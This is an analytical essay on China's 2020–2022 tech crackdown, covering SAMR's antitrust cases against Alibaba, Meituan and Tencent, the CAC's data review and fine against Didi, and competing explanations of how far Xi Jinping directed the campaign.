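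Opening up to competitors took longest. Around the time of the closure, Taobao and Tmall began to accept WeChat Pay, the payment service of Alibaba's main rival, Tencent. China Policy's *Alibaba completes three-year state rectification and integrates WeChat Pay* describes progress as slow until late 2023, when a weak economy led technology companies to cut businesses that were doing badly. Alibaba may have accepted WeChat Pay because it needed the customers, and the guidance may only have made the decision easier.

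Alibaba had lost market share by then. Jing Daily's *Alibaba concludes regulatory overhaul* (2024) cites DBS Bank's estimate that Alibaba held 52% of Chinese e-commerce in 2021 and a Goldman Sachs report from 2023 that put the figure at 41%. The two banks may have measured different things. Alibaba's share was shrinking before SAMR intervened, so the case can explain only part of the decline.

### Meituan and Tencent

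SAMR next began investigating Meituan, the largest food delivery company, in April 2021 and announced the result on 8 October. Meituan had charged restaurants different rates, and delayed putting some of them online, to get them to sign exclusive deals. SAMR fined it 3.442 billion yuan, or 3% of its 2020 sales in China, and made it return 1.289 billion yuan in deposits that restaurants had paid under those deals. Shanghai's regulator applied the same 3% rate to a small company that delivered food to English speakers, fining it 1.17 million yuan. These details come from the National Anti-Monopoly Bureau's *中国反垄断执法年度报告（2021）*, the official report on that year's enforcement.

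Tencent did not face a case of this kind. The report lists three platform companies punished for abusing a dominant position in 2021, and Tencent is not one of them. SAMR acted against Tencent's acquisitions instead.

In July 2021 SAMR blocked a merger between Huya and Douyu, two sites where people watch others play video games. Tencent, which had filed the merger for approval, was already strong in games and game streaming. SAMR was concerned that after the merger Tencent could refuse to license its games to other streaming sites and deny other game makers a place to promote their games. Tencent offered commitments, but SAMR found them inadequate. This was the first platform merger China had prohibited, and the third merger of any kind since the Anti-Monopoly Law took effect. SAMR finished reviewing 28 platform mergers that year and approved the other 27 without conditions.

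The second case concerned a five-year-old deal. In 2016 Tencent bought 61.64% of China Music Group without notifying the regulator, and the combined business became Tencent Music. Two weeks after blocking the streaming merger, SAMR ordered Tencent to give up its exclusive music rights within 30 days. It still allowed exclusive deals with independent musicians for up to three years and on new songs for up to 30 days. It also barred Tencent from driving up competitors' costs by paying very large advances for rights. SAMR fined Tencent 500,000 yuan, while Alibaba's fine was about 36,000 times as large.

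The size of the fine understates the effect on Tencent, because SAMR had also forced it to change how an existing business bought its main product. But neither decision affected WeChat, the messaging app at the centre of the company, or stopped Tencent from making games. The consequences for Tencent were mild compared with what happened to Ant's lending.

### Why SAMR had waited

The music deal was one of many that companies had not reported. In 2021 SAMR and the companies themselves reviewed more than a thousand suspected cases, and SAMR fined platform companies for 98 of them. Those fined included Tencent, Alibaba, Meituan, Didi, JD.com, Baidu and ByteDance. SAMR found so many violations in one year that it had probably not been looking very hard before.

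These companies' mergers often went unreviewed, partly because many of the companies relied on VIE contracts, and a review would have seemed to approve a structure that Beijing preferred to leave unsettled. SAMR changed course with guidelines for platform companies, which it drafted in November 2020 and finished the following February. Davis Polk's *China Antitrust Review 2021* recorded more merger filings and more cases against large platforms after that. Companies also had little financial reason to file, because the penalty for not filing was at most 500,000 yuan, which could be less than their lawyers would charge. And many deals involved stakes of under 50%, which a buyer could say gave it no control, although SAMR now treats a veto over major decisions as control.

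The agency was also weak. According to Yeo's review of *High Wire*, Angela Huyue Zhang's book on the crackdown, the commerce ministry, the state planner and an agency for industry and commerce shared competition enforcement until 2018, and rivalries continued after SAMR took it over. In October 2021 SAMR still had only a little over 40 antitrust staff, unnamed sources told Bloomberg. Courts had not encouraged bold cases either. In 2014 the Supreme People's Court declined to find Tencent dominant in a suit brought by the software company Qihoo, and stressed how quickly internet markets change.

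Zhang puts more weight on incentives, according to Yan's (2025) review of *High Wire*. She argues that top leaders wanted Chinese technology companies to grow, and officials had little to gain by getting in the way. Corruption made some officials passive, the campaign against corruption then made others too cautious to act, and local governments protected their own companies. She attributes the later overreach to officials' wish to please top leaders.

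I find the first half of this more convincing than the second, at least for Alibaba. The legal doubt about VIEs explains why SAMR ignored mergers, but not why it left exclusive contracts alone, since it could investigate those without approving anything. Lack of staff explains slow work, but the same small staff finished the Alibaba case in under four months, while the Qualcomm investigation had taken 15. The main change by December 2020 was that the leadership had made monopolies a priority. That also gave Alibaba a reason to cooperate, which would have made the case much quicker. A 4% fine for well-documented conduct is also a poor example of overreach.

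The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) benefited from the campaign. On 18 November 2021 its antitrust arm became the National Anti-Monopoly Bureau, with three divisions and a SAMR vice-minister, Gan Lin, as its head, according to Clifford Chance's *Asia Pacific Quarterly Antitrust Briefing Q4 2021* (2022). The bureau stayed under SAMR but rose to deputy-ministerial rank. Rank matters in China's bureaucracy because one agency can't easily give orders to another of equal rank. Caixin Global's *Help Wanted* (2021) reported that more than half of SAMR's 33 civil service openings for 2022 were in antitrust. Bloomberg's sources expected the antitrust staff to reach 100 and then, within five years, 150.

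### Law or political instruction?

The National Anti-Monopoly Bureau defends the case by arguing that forced exclusivity hurt small merchants and left shoppers with less choice, and that companies had largely stopped it by the end of 2021. The decision contains strong evidence of harm to merchants. The claim that the practice largely stopped comes from the agency responsible for stopping it, but a fine this large would probably have made most companies reconsider.

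Xie, a lawyer, found that the decision also followed the standard steps of an abuse case. Analysts who spoke to Zhou, Ye and Zhang of the South China Morning Post saw its length, about 12,000 words, as a sign of growing competence. A post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2021) suggested that SAMR used Article 17, despite the difficulty of defining a market, because it carried the heaviest fine.

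The bureau does not separate law from politics. Its report on 2021 opens by describing its work as carrying out the decision of the Party's central leadership and the State Council to strengthen antitrust enforcement and prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital". *中国反垄断执法年度报告 (2023)*, its report on 2023, gives a working motto that begins with putting politics first. Chinese agencies routinely write like this, so such phrases are weak evidence that anyone ordered the Alibaba fine in particular. The timing is better evidence that the agency had permission. Most likely, politics decided when SAMR would enforce the law and against whom, while existing law defined the offence and largely decided what SAMR had to prove.

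Alibaba did not contest the case, so no court tested SAMR's reasoning. SAMR sent Alibaba its proposed findings on 6 April 2021. Alibaba gave up its right to respond or ask for a hearing, so SAMR was able to issue its final decision on 10 April. Alibaba then had 60 days to ask for a review or sue, but on the day of the fine it accepted the penalty "with sincerity" in *A Letter to Our Customers and to the Community*.

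Alibaba had ordinary commercial reasons to pay the fine rather than sue. It could afford the fine, and SAMR had Alibaba employees' messages and had counted the company's cooperation in its favour. Alibaba also still had to deal with the same government over Ant, its licences and future mergers, and suing one agency might have annoyed others. Even a company with a good chance of winning on the market definition would have had reason to pay. Because Alibaba did not sue, no judge has ruled on whether SAMR defined the market correctly or whether merchants signed against their will.

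## Why was Didi punished, and what did the data rules add?

The competition regulator justified Alibaba's fine with an established law and a long published decision. The CAC, the internet regulator, gave much less justification for punishing Didi. No Chinese law had stopped Didi from listing in New York. When the CAC fined the company a year later, it cited data that Didi's apps had taken from passengers and drivers, and did not mention the listing. The CAC probably acted because Didi went ahead with the share sale after officials had asked it to wait. But no agency had clear authority over such listings, and the agencies involved do not seem to have agreed on whether Didi could list.

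### Eighteen months without new users

Didi dominates ride-hailing in China. Caixin's *How Didi’s Rush to Raise Funds in U.S. Backfired* (2021) reported that Didi had 493 million users a year and 15 million drivers, and described an oddly quiet listing in New York on 30 June 2021. Executives did not ring the bell, and employees heard the news several hours after trading began. Didi raised $4.4 billion, the most by a Chinese company in the United States since Alibaba in 2014.

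The CAC's Cybersecurity Review Office opened the review and froze new sign-ups on 2 July. On 4 July the CAC ordered app stores to remove the main Didi app, and on 9 July it added 25 more of the company's apps. On 16 July officials from at least seven agencies, including the police and state security ministries, arrived at Didi to carry out the review, according to China Policy's *Didi provoked Beijing's fury*. The business kept running because people who already had the app could still order a car. In the last quarter of 2021, Didi earned 37.5 billion yuan from its Chinese ride business, 15% less than a year earlier, though Covid restrictions may explain part of the fall.

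In November unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the CAC had asked Didi's executives for a plan to leave the New York exchange because it feared sensitive data would leak. The report, carried in Fortune's *China’s regulators, in an unprecedented move, ask Didi to develop plans* (2021), also described a proposal by Beijing's city government for an investment that would give state firms effective control of Didi. The investment would have moved the state from veto power to something near operating control. By July 2022 Didi had announced no such deal, and its founder, Cheng Wei, was still chairman and chief executive.

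Didi announced on 3 December 2021 that it would move its listing from New York to Hong Kong. The Hong Kong plan then stalled over further data security problems and the shares fell 44%, according to China Briefing's *How Did Didi Run Afoul of China’s Cybersecurity Regulators?*. In May 2022 more than 90% of shareholders voted to delist from New York anyway. The CAC announced its fine of 8.026 billion yuan on 21 July, after the delisting. In January 2023 Didi began to register new users again, and its app returned to Chinese app stores. Didi reported revenue of 192.4 billion yuan for that year, more than in 2021.

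### What officials told Didi before it listed

The Wall Street Journal reported on 5 July 2021 that, weeks before Didi's listing, the CAC had suggested delaying it and had urged the company to check its network security. According to a summary by Euronews (2021), a person close to the company told the paper that Didi went ahead because investors wanted a big payout. Fortune (2021) reported that CAC officials had also worried about what Didi's maps displayed.

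Didi replied that it had not known a review was coming. That doesn't rebut the report, because Didi could have ignored the advice without expecting a review.

Unnamed officials gave a harsher account. In the South China Morning Post's *Didi Chuxing ‘forced its way’ to a New York listing*, a regulatory source said Didi had gone public without completing the CAC's data assessment. A few days later the same newspaper reported that regulators suspected deliberate deceit. Some officials privately used the phrase *yang feng yin wei* (obeying in public while defying in private), which the Party uses for disloyal members.

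Yet the South China Morning Post's *China’s regulators suspect Didi’s US listing was ‘deliberate act of deceit’* also contains some of the best evidence in Didi's favor. One source said that CAC officials had made their request in a meeting and that nobody had kept a written record. The newspaper described the dispute as being about how firm the request had been. The CAC treats such a talk as an instruction, but Didi seems to have treated it as advice. One source accepted that the listing had complied with every applicable Chinese law.

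Didi was also hearing from other agencies. A person close to the regulators told Caixin that the regulators had "approved in principle" but wanted the data questions settled first. A lawyer close to Didi said that no investment bank would have taken the deal without a sign of approval from the CSRC, the securities regulator. The lawyer's inference is plausible, though he or she had a reason to defend the company.

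The advice on where to list was also unclear. In 2020 the CSRC did not support a Didi listing in Hong Kong, according to Caixin's sources. By 2021 the CSRC and the CAC had separately raised Hong Kong with Didi as an alternative to New York, according to a Financial Times report cited by Verdict.

Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. The listing had embarrassed the CAC, so it was better off blaming deceit by Didi than an unclear instruction. Didi's side preferred to blame confusion among the agencies. A source close to Didi argued that regulators would have stepped in if there had been a problem, but this argument is weak because the CAC had no procedure for stopping the sale.

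The China Project's *Didi debacle highlights weaknesses in regulatory coordination, but it's not decoupling* interpreted the affair as a breakdown in coordination between financial and cybersecurity regulators, who had never given companies clear guidance on foreign listings. The government's next steps support that reading, because they suggest it had no settled position when Didi sold its shares. On 6 July the Party and the State Council promised new rules on overseas listings, and on 10 July, ten days after the sale, the CAC issued a draft rule.

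Still, Didi was aware of the risk. It had filed for the listing in April, days after market regulators summoned it and 33 other internet companies and threatened severe punishment. Its prospectus included 60 pages on risks. SoftBank, its largest foreign shareholder, gave up its board seat, and Didi told staff not to discuss the share sale on social media. Didi most likely knew the CAC was unhappy, judged that the CAC could not legally stop the listing, and expected the other agencies' tolerance to protect it afterwards. On this reading, it defied one agency while the state as a whole was undecided. None of these accounts reports an order from Xi.

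### The case the CAC published

The CAC's case consists of a short notice and a set of answers by an unnamed official, which Webster (2022), in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*, translated. The CAC counted 16 violations in eight groups:

- Didi illegally took 11.96 million screenshots from users' photo albums.
- It collected too much clipboard and app-list information, 8.32 billion items in all.
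- It collected too much personal information about passengers, including 107 million items of facial recognition data and 153 million home and work addresses.
- It recorded precise locations too often, 167 million times, for example while the app ran in the background.
- It collected too much information on drivers' education and stored 57.8 million of their identity numbers unencrypted.
- It analysed passengers' travel intentions, home cities and trips away without clearly telling them, which made up 55.8 billion items.
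- It repeatedly asked carpool passengers for phone permissions it did not need.
- It failed to explain clearly 19 purposes for which it processed data.

These add up to the CAC's total of 64.709 billion items. About 54 billion of them, or 83%, come from the analysis of travel intentions. An app that predicts a passenger's destination each time she opens it would quickly produce that many. The unencrypted identity numbers add very little to the total, though they look much more dangerous.

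None of the eight groups concerns sending data abroad, although a source close to the CAC had said in July 2021 that this was the subject of the review. The CAC wrote that the review had also found data handling that seriously affected national security, but that it would not publish the details, so outsiders can't tell how serious those findings were.

The CAC also accused Didi of refusing "clear requirements" from supervisors, evading supervision and *yang feng yin wei*, the phrase officials had used in private a year before. In DigiChina's *Unpacking the DiDi Decision* (2022), Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group asked whether this charge referred to Didi's data practices or to its rushed share sale. The repeated phrase suggests that it referred at least partly to the share sale. If so, the CAC was calling an instruction clear even though officials had given it orally and Didi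 had apparently misread it. But the CAC also wrote that Didi had failed to make thorough corrections when ordered to, and that alone might explain the phrase.

### Five per cent of 160.5 billion yuan

The CAC cited three laws and did not publish its calculation. Only one of them, the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), allows a fine near this size. It caps fines for serious violations at 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue, but doesn't specify whether that means revenue in China or worldwide. Lawyers interpreted the fine differently. Reed Smith (2022) calculated that it was 4.6% of Didi's total revenue for 2021, just under the ceiling, while DLA Piper (2022) concluded that the CAC had taken 5% of local revenue.

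Didi's accounts favour the second reading:

8.026 billion ÷ 173.827 billion (total revenue) = 4.6%

8.026 billion ÷ 160.521 billion (Chinese ride business) = 5.0%

The second result matches the fine to the last published digit, so the CAC very probably calculated it this way. But "local revenue" is slightly too broad a name for the base, because Didi reported another 9.7 billion yuan from "other initiatives", which included bike-sharing and freight in China, and the CAC apparently left it out. At 5% of total revenue, the fine would have been about 8.69 billion yuan.

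The CAC appears to have fined Didi the maximum for the revenue base it chose, whereas SAMR had fined Alibaba well below the maximum it could have imposed. The CAC also fined Cheng Wei and Didi's president, Liu Qing, 1 million yuan each, the most the law allows for an individual. Didi's fine was then the largest ever imposed for breaking data protection rules, ahead of Amazon's $877 million fine in Europe, according to Mayer Brown (2022).

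Mingli Shi, writing for DigiChina, raised two legal objections. One was that the PIPL only lets the CAC coordinate privacy work and leaves enforcement to other departments, yet the CAC signed the decision alone. This objection looks weak because Article 60 also gives the CAC related supervision work and counts it among the agencies that may impose fines.

Her other objection, that the CAC applied laws retroactively, is stronger. By the CAC's account, the violations ran for seven years, from June 2015 to July 2022, but the PIPL had been in force for less than nine months by the end. The CAC could fairly apply the PIPL to conduct that continued after it took effect in November 2021, but it did not publish how much of the conduct took place after that date.

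Jamie Horsley of Yale Law School objected in the same forum that the CAC had published nothing as detailed as SAMR's decision on Alibaba. Other companies could learn from the Alibaba decision which contracts to drop. They could learn from the Didi case to stop copying users' clipboards, but not what the CAC thought had endangered national security.

The CAC fined Didi Global even though the company is registered in the Cayman Islands. 張, 志賀 and 郭 (2022), lawyers at a Japanese firm, described the case as the first PIPL penalty on an entity outside China. The CAC reasoned that Didi Global was responsible for what each Chinese business line did because it made the major decisions for all of them.

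### What the new rules required

When the CAC opened its review in July 2021, neither the PIPL nor the Data Security Law was in force. The agency relied on review rules from 2020, which dealt with the security of "network products and services" that operators of critical infrastructure buy, as DigiChina's *CAC Announces ‘Cybersecurity Review’ of Ride-Hailing Giant Didi, Just After Its IPO* (2021) explained. Nobody had publicly accused Didi of buying anything unsafe. Three sets of rules soon gave the CAC a clearer legal basis.

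The Data Security Law took effect on 1 September 2021. It covers data handling in China, and handling abroad that harms Chinese interests. It requires stricter protection for "important data" but doesn't define the term, and tells ministries and regions to draw up catalogues of such data in their own fields. The CAC's data export rules, published in July 2022, defined important data in general terms as data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or misused.

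That definition is broad enough to worry almost any large company, but the August 2021 rules for the car industry were more concrete. They listed traffic around military zones, traffic volumes that reflect the state of the economy, and personal information on more than 100,000 people. Didi surely held such data, since it had records of millions of trips and a licence to make high-resolution maps, but the CAC never publicly classified any of it as important data. In March 2024 the CAC eased the problem somewhat by telling companies they need not treat data as important in export applications unless an authority had notified them or published a list.

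Fines under the Data Security Law cannot exceed 10 million yuan, about what Didi took in every half hour in 2021. The law also lets regulators suspend a business or revoke its licence, which can hurt a company more.

The PIPL took effect on 1 November 2021. It covers companies that handle the personal information of people in China, including foreign companies that sell to them or analyse their behaviour. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, and may collect only what its purpose requires. For example, a ride-hailing app needs a passenger's location to send a car but doesn't need the contents of her clipboard. Companies must also take extra care with sensitive information, such as facial data and records of a person's movements.

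The revised Cybersecurity Review Measures, which took effect on 15 February 2022, require a platform holding personal information on more than a million users to apply for a review before it lists in a foreign country. Didi had nearly 500 million users, and few consumer internet companies large enough to list have fewer than a million.

A ride-hailing company with 20 million users that wanted to list in New York that spring would first have sent the review office its draft listing documents and its own analysis of the security risks. The office had 10 working days to decide whether a review was necessary. If it was, the office had up to 45 more working days to reach a preliminary view of the risks, including the risk that a foreign government might obtain the company's data. The other agencies then had 15 working days to respond, and if they agreed, the company received the decision.

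If they disagreed, the case went to a special review of 90 working days, which the office could extend without a fixed limit. The Party's internet commission had to approve the result. Even if the special review was not extended, the whole procedure could take 160 working days, more than seven months. Few share sales go ahead after such a wait, so the office could probably stop one without refusing it.

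The trigger does not apply to listings in Hong Kong, because the rule refers to foreign countries. This gave companies a reason to list there and let Beijing steer them away from foreign exchanges without a ban. A company listing in Hong Kong could still face a review if officials thought its data raised security concerns.

### How the CAC gained from the case

The CAC was not prominent in the crackdown in the spring of 2021. Its review of Didi was the first it had publicly aimed at a Chinese company, and it had spent four years competing with the police ministry to lead reviews of network products, according to The China Project. Less than eight months after Didi's listing, the CAC could legally examine nearly every large internet company that wanted to sell shares abroad. The securities regulator, long the obvious agency to consult about a listing, became one of the agencies responsible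 for these reviews.

The CAC kept other powers after it let Didi back into the app stores. Since September 2022 it has run security assessments of important data and large volumes of personal information leaving China. The Didi case also showed that the agency could begin with a secret security review and end with a privacy fine of 5% of revenue. Shi guessed that regulators would find such a decision easier the next time. In 2023 the agency led the drafting of China's rules on generative AI.

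The data rules also limited what outsiders could learn about Didi. American investors sued the company for failing to disclose the CAC's warnings, and asked for its communications with Chinese officials. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval (Favro, *Addressing Cross-Border Discovery*). Didi therefore submitted more than 40,000 documents to Chinese authorities, who let it hand over about 37,000 in full and 1,500 with redactions, and made it withhold about 2,100. Kaplan's 2025 order in *In re DiDi Global Inc. Securities Litigation* does not name these authorities, so the CAC's role in the vetting is unknown.

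Kaplan, the judge, accepted that Chinese law barred disclosure of the withheld documents, but he ordered Didi to describe them properly, since its log called almost every one "government information". He separately ordered the company to answer questions on what officials had asked about its data and security before the listing. Didi agreed to pay $740 million while denying wrongdoing, and Kaplan approved the settlement in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Didi's $740 Million IPO Investor Settlement Gets Court Approval* (2026). The settlement and the CAC's fine together cost Didi about $1.9 billion, or 44% of what it had raised in New York. The settlement also meant that no trial would establish what officials had told Didi before it listed.

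## Was the crackdown one plan from the top or many agencies at once?

Observers disagree about whether Xi Jinping planned the whole crackdown, but the evidence on internet companies better fits the view that agencies pursued their own aims once they thought he would approve. Financial regulators stopped Ant's share sale, SAMR fined Alibaba and the CAC punished Didi, each under different laws. The leadership decided in late 2020 that regulators should get tough, but the regulators had often begun the work already and seem to have chosen most of the targets and penalties themselves. The main exception is the July 2021 ban on for-profit tutoring, which a Party commission under Xi approved two months before it was published.

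### Which came first, the signal or the action?

The Politburo gave the campaign its slogan on 11 December 2020, when it promised to fight monopolies and rein in "disorderly capital expansion", according to Caixin's *China’s Politburo Vows to Strengthen Anti-Monopoly Efforts* (2020). The South China Morning Post's *China targets monopolies in warning to keep big capital in check* noted that the Politburo had never specifically targeted the expansion of capital before. A week later, the leadership's annual economic policy conference made the slogan one of its eight tasks for 2021.

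The slogan named no company or offence, and people understood it differently. In an article on the news site Huanqiu, Zhu Ning of Tsinghua University worried about monopoly profits and capital's influence on the media, while Tang Jianwei, an economist at a state bank, complained that internet companies fought over web traffic and neglected basic science. A cabinet think tank later published its own explanation, which the American think tank CSIS translated as *Disorderly Expansion of Capital*.

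SAMR published draft antitrust guidelines for platforms in November 2020, a month before the slogan appeared. On 14 December, three days after the Politburo met, it fined Alibaba and two other companies 500,000 yuan each for old deals they had not reported. It can hardly have prepared those cases in three days. Johnson mentions a report that the antitrust investigation of Alibaba began in July 2020, before Jack Ma's speech. But SAMR did not announce that investigation until 24 December, after the leadership had declared monopolies a priority.

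Events followed a similar order in finance, though the signal came from a different body. The central bank had been drafting rules for companies like Ant since 2018. According to *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang 2022), a committee under Vice-Premier Liu He that coordinated the financial regulators decided on 31 October 2020 that similar financial businesses should face the same regulation. The regulators published their draft lending rules two days later, more than five weeks before the Politburo used its slogan.

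On 15 March 2021 Xi chaired a meeting on platforms at the Central Commission for Financial and Economic Affairs, which sets the Party's economic policy. The official account in PLA Daily (2021) described the industry's development as good overall, but said that some companies broke the rules and that regulation had not kept up. China Daily carried Xinhua's English report as *Xi stresses growth of platform economy, carbon neutrality* (2021). Huang (2021), in Bloomberg's *China President Xi Jinping singles out 'platform' companies*, took the meeting as a sign that the crackdown was only beginning. An official could have found support in the account for either a favourable view of the industry or a further crackdown.

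The state planner, the central bank and SAMR reported to that meeting on platforms. PLA Daily did not list the CAC among them, yet less than four months later the CAC launched its review of Didi, the most disruptive action of the campaign. The CAC's absence from the list is only weak evidence that the review was not part of a plan, since such accounts leave a lot out.

Xi chaired the same commission again on 17 August 2021, when it discussed "common prosperity", the Party's term for narrowing the gap between rich and poor through taxes, wages and donations. The term was much older, and the Party had promised progress towards it in October 2020. By the time of the August meeting, regulators had already restructured Ant, fined Alibaba and begun to investigate Meituan and Didi, so the meeting cannot have caused those actions. Its clearest effect was on the companies' own spending. Tencent promised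 50 billion yuan for common prosperity within days, and Alibaba promised 100 billion yuan in early September. Neither company was responding to a published order, so the pledges are a fairly clear example of steering power.

Public dates can be misleading, however, because leaders often instruct officials well before they tell the public. Caixin's *Xi Vows to Support Healthy Development of $6 Trillion Tech Sector* (2021) reported that Xi told the Politburo in October 2021 to prevent platform monopolies and to protect workers and consumers. The main text of that speech appeared only in January 2022, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping’s Speech to the Politburo Study Session on the Digital Economy* (2022). SAMR may therefore have known in November 2020 what the Politburo would announce in December. Such early notice would not explain the central bank's rules, though, because the bank had worked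 on them for two years.

### Tutoring and video games

On 24 July 2021 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council published an order on private tutoring. Companies that taught school subjects to children in compulsory education had to become non-profit. They could no longer raise money on stock markets, or teach those subjects at weekends or in school holidays. When the text leaked a day early, the shares of New Oriental and TAL, two large tutoring companies listed in New York, fell by more than half.

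In this case the signal from the top clearly came first. In March 2021 Xi publicly called disorder in the tutoring business a stubborn disease. On 21 May the Party's reform commission, which he chairs, approved the order. Market regulators had fined several tutoring companies that spring for offences such as misleading advertising, but they were punishing misconduct in a business they still treated as legitimate. No regulator had the authority to abolish the industry's profits on its own.

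The limit on children's gaming came about differently. On 30 August 2021 the National Press and Publication Administration, which belongs to the Party's propaganda department, restricted under-18s to playing online games from 8pm to 9pm on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. In 2019 the same agency had limited them to 90 minutes on an ordinary day. The new rule cut a child's allowance in a week without public holidays from 10.5 hours to 3.

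On the same day, Xi chaired a reform commission meeting that approved a document on competition policy. The official account of the meeting did not mention games. It is fairly likely that the agency had private instructions, since it sits inside the propaganda department. But it could have tightened its own two-year-old rule without a plan for the whole technology industry, because toughness was popular with its superiors at the time.

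### Four explanations

Johnson makes the fullest case that Xi designed the crackdown. He argues that it continued a programme Xi had announced in January 2013, when he told the Central Committee that the Soviet Union had collapsed partly because its Party lost its ideology and its control over organisations. Xi first secured the army, the security services and the propaganda system, and then turned to private business. Johnson also cites a speech of April 2020 in which Xi called state-owned companies and the "real economy" the foundation of the country's strength. The weakness of this argument is that Xi had already led the Party for eight years by the autumn of 2020 and, despite these beliefs, had let Alibaba and Tencent grow enormously.

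Others think regulation was overdue. *The Dreary and the Dramatic*, an essay on the Australian academic website The China Story, rejects the account in which an angry Xi punished Ma and then went after everyone else. Officials began drafting the privacy law in 2018. In 2019 the State Council published a list of the platform economy's problems, including exploited delivery drivers and telephone fraud, and assigned particular ministries to fix them. Many of the remedies resembled European ones. The essay also explains that Beijing could tolerate such heavy stock market losses because most of the companies had listed abroad, so many of the shareholders who lost money were foreigners.

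The political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argue that China has moved from state capitalism, in which the government used its ownership of companies mainly to promote growth, to "party-state capitalism", in which the Party puts its own security and survival first. They point to Party organisations inside private companies, state funds that buy stakes in those companies, and demands that businesspeople be politically loyal. On this view, the fines of 2021 were one episode in a slower change. Johnson would agree with much of this, but he puts more weight on one man's strategy.

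The fourth explanation is Angela Huyue Zhang's "dynamic pyramid". The 2022 article contains an earlier version called "HAPPY", which stands for hierarchy, adaptable leadership, parochial regulators, pliant companies and a public that must "yelp" to be heard.

### Zhang's loop, one step at a time

Zhang's pyramid has the top leaders at its peak, then the regulators, then the companies, and at the bottom the people who use the platforms or work for them. Each level depends on the one above it, and a cycle follows:

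1. The leaders want growth and tell officials to be lenient. In May 2020 the government's annual report still asked for what Zhang translates as a "cautious and tolerant" approach to platforms.
2. Regulators do little. Their superiors decide their careers, and the campaign against corruption has made them cautious. Companies lobby, and they exploit gaps between agencies, as Ant did.
3. Bad news travels slowly. Users have few ways to complain because of censorship, and regulators don't report problems that they have failed to solve. The leaders hear mostly about success.
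4. A crisis breaks the silence. After Ma's speech, Zhang writes, the regulators decided to withhold nothing more and reported the matter to the leaders. A newspaper affiliated with the central bank attacked Ma's arguments for three days.
5. The leaders react quickly, and every agency wants to prove its loyalty. Agencies also use the chance to gain power, and few companies dare to challenge them in court.
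6. The damage builds up. Investors leave and founders lose heart, but this news also reaches the leaders slowly. When it does, they order a retreat, regulators become lenient again, and problems start to accumulate for the next round.

The evidence for the fifth step is good. In January 2021 the central bank published draft rules under which dominant payment companies could be broken up. But only SAMR could enforce the competition law, and that law did not allow it to break up a company for abusing its dominance. When SAMR and other agencies summoned technology companies that April over exclusive contracts, the online retailer JD.com also promised to obey the laws on consumer protection, advertising and prices, which SAMR enforces too. After the December slogan, the provincial governments of Zhejiang, Sichuan and Anhui all stressed antitrust at their own economic conferences, according to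 a second article on Huanqiu.

The third step is weaker. The 2019 State Council document shows that the top of the government knew about many of the problems more than a year before the crackdown. The Party's central leadership had also approved the central bank's rules for companies like Ant before Ma spoke. In December 2020 Han Wenxiu, an official in the office of the Party's economic commission, admitted that regulation had lagged or been missing. But that could be because leaders didn't know about the problems or because they knew and preferred growth.

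Lizhi Liu, a political economist, puts more weight on the leaders' preferences. In the China Focus interview *Click Click Boom w/ Lizhi Liu*, she describes "strategic nonregulation" as a feature of how China governed e-commerce. Zhang also counts the leaders' support for the industry among the causes of lax regulation, so the two accounts overlap. They differ on what would have shortened the lax period. Better reporting from regulators would have helped if the leaders were ignorant, but it would have had little effect if they had chosen lax regulation.

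### What the reviewers objected to

Yan finds the book *High Wire* too diplomatic about Xi, whom she regards as the mastermind of the crackdown. Zhang was blunter than the book in an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *China's Tech Tightrope*. She said one could think of the top leadership as one person, because Xi controls it. But he lacks the time and expertise to handle everything, she said, so officials keep some discretion and can present their own interests as his wishes. This is a reasonable answer to Yan, because Xi's dominance explains why every agency watches him but doesn't show that he planned what each of them did.

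Yan also recalls research she did in China more than a decade ago, when staff at online services followed daily censorship instructions that propaganda officials sent to their phones. This evidence is a more serious problem for the model than her complaint about Xi, because censorship did not swing between neglect and crackdown. Zhang herself told Hendrix that the government had been strict about online speech from the start. The cycle probably applies best where the leaders' goals conflict, as growth and financial stability did in Ant's case. The leaders had much less reason to hesitate over political speech.

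Yeo questions Zhang's claim that the CAC lacks capacity, because the agency is close to the Party and has power over other agencies. Both could be right if the CAC has plenty of political authority but too few specialists. It would then be easier for the agency to remove an app from a store than to supervise what the app does every day.

Yeo also points out that nobody has identified the conditions under which lenient regulation turns harsh. Zhang's model predicts that a crisis will trigger the change, but not which crisis will be enough. In 2018, many Chinese savers lost their money in online lending between individuals, and two passengers of Didi's carpool service were murdered. Regulators responded in both cases, but neither scandal set off a campaign against the whole industry.

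### How the explanations fare

The four explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | When agencies act | How they work together | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's design | After instructions from the centre | Closely, with a division of labour | Little retreat, or a tactical one |
| Dynamic pyramid | In a rush, after a crisis and a signal | As rivals, often beyond their powers | A reversal when the damage becomes clear |
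| Overdue regulation | When their drafts are ready | Loosely, each in its own field | The rules and the new staff remain |
| Party-state capitalism | Gradually, over many years | Through Party bodies and state stakes | Political control remains when fines stop |

None of the explanations fully accounts for the timing. The preparation fits the view that regulation was overdue, since the central bank, SAMR and the privacy law's drafters had all started work before October 2020. The rush that followed fits Zhang's account better, because officials who were just finishing their drafts would probably not have halted Ant's listing at the last moment. Party-state capitalism explains why the leadership was suspicious of powerful private companies, but not why it acted in autumn 2020.

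The strongest evidence against a single plan is the signs of poor coordination between agencies. According to Zhang, the securities regulator fast-tracked Ant's listing to boost Shanghai's new technology board while the central bank was trying to tighten the rules on Ant. If the leadership had already planned to rein in Ant, it would probably have told the securities regulator to slow down. The agencies that dealt with Didi also seem to have disagreed about its listing. The China Story found little sign of coordination in the dozens of policy documents it considered. Propaganda was better coordinated. In Zhang's account, state media and regulators worked together to turn public opinion against Ant and Didi.

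Zhang's account is strongest on the government's reversal. A draft of Zhang (2021) dated 28 July 2021, four days after the tutoring order, already described Chinese policy as moving between very lax and very harsh enforcement. The government began to ease about eight months later. Zhang was right about the direction, but she did not predict the date, and the published article left open whether the campaign would have lasting effects. Johnson, by contrast, cited a speech Xi gave in December 2021 as proof that the campaign was far from over. The easing can still be read as a tactical pause, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against that reading.

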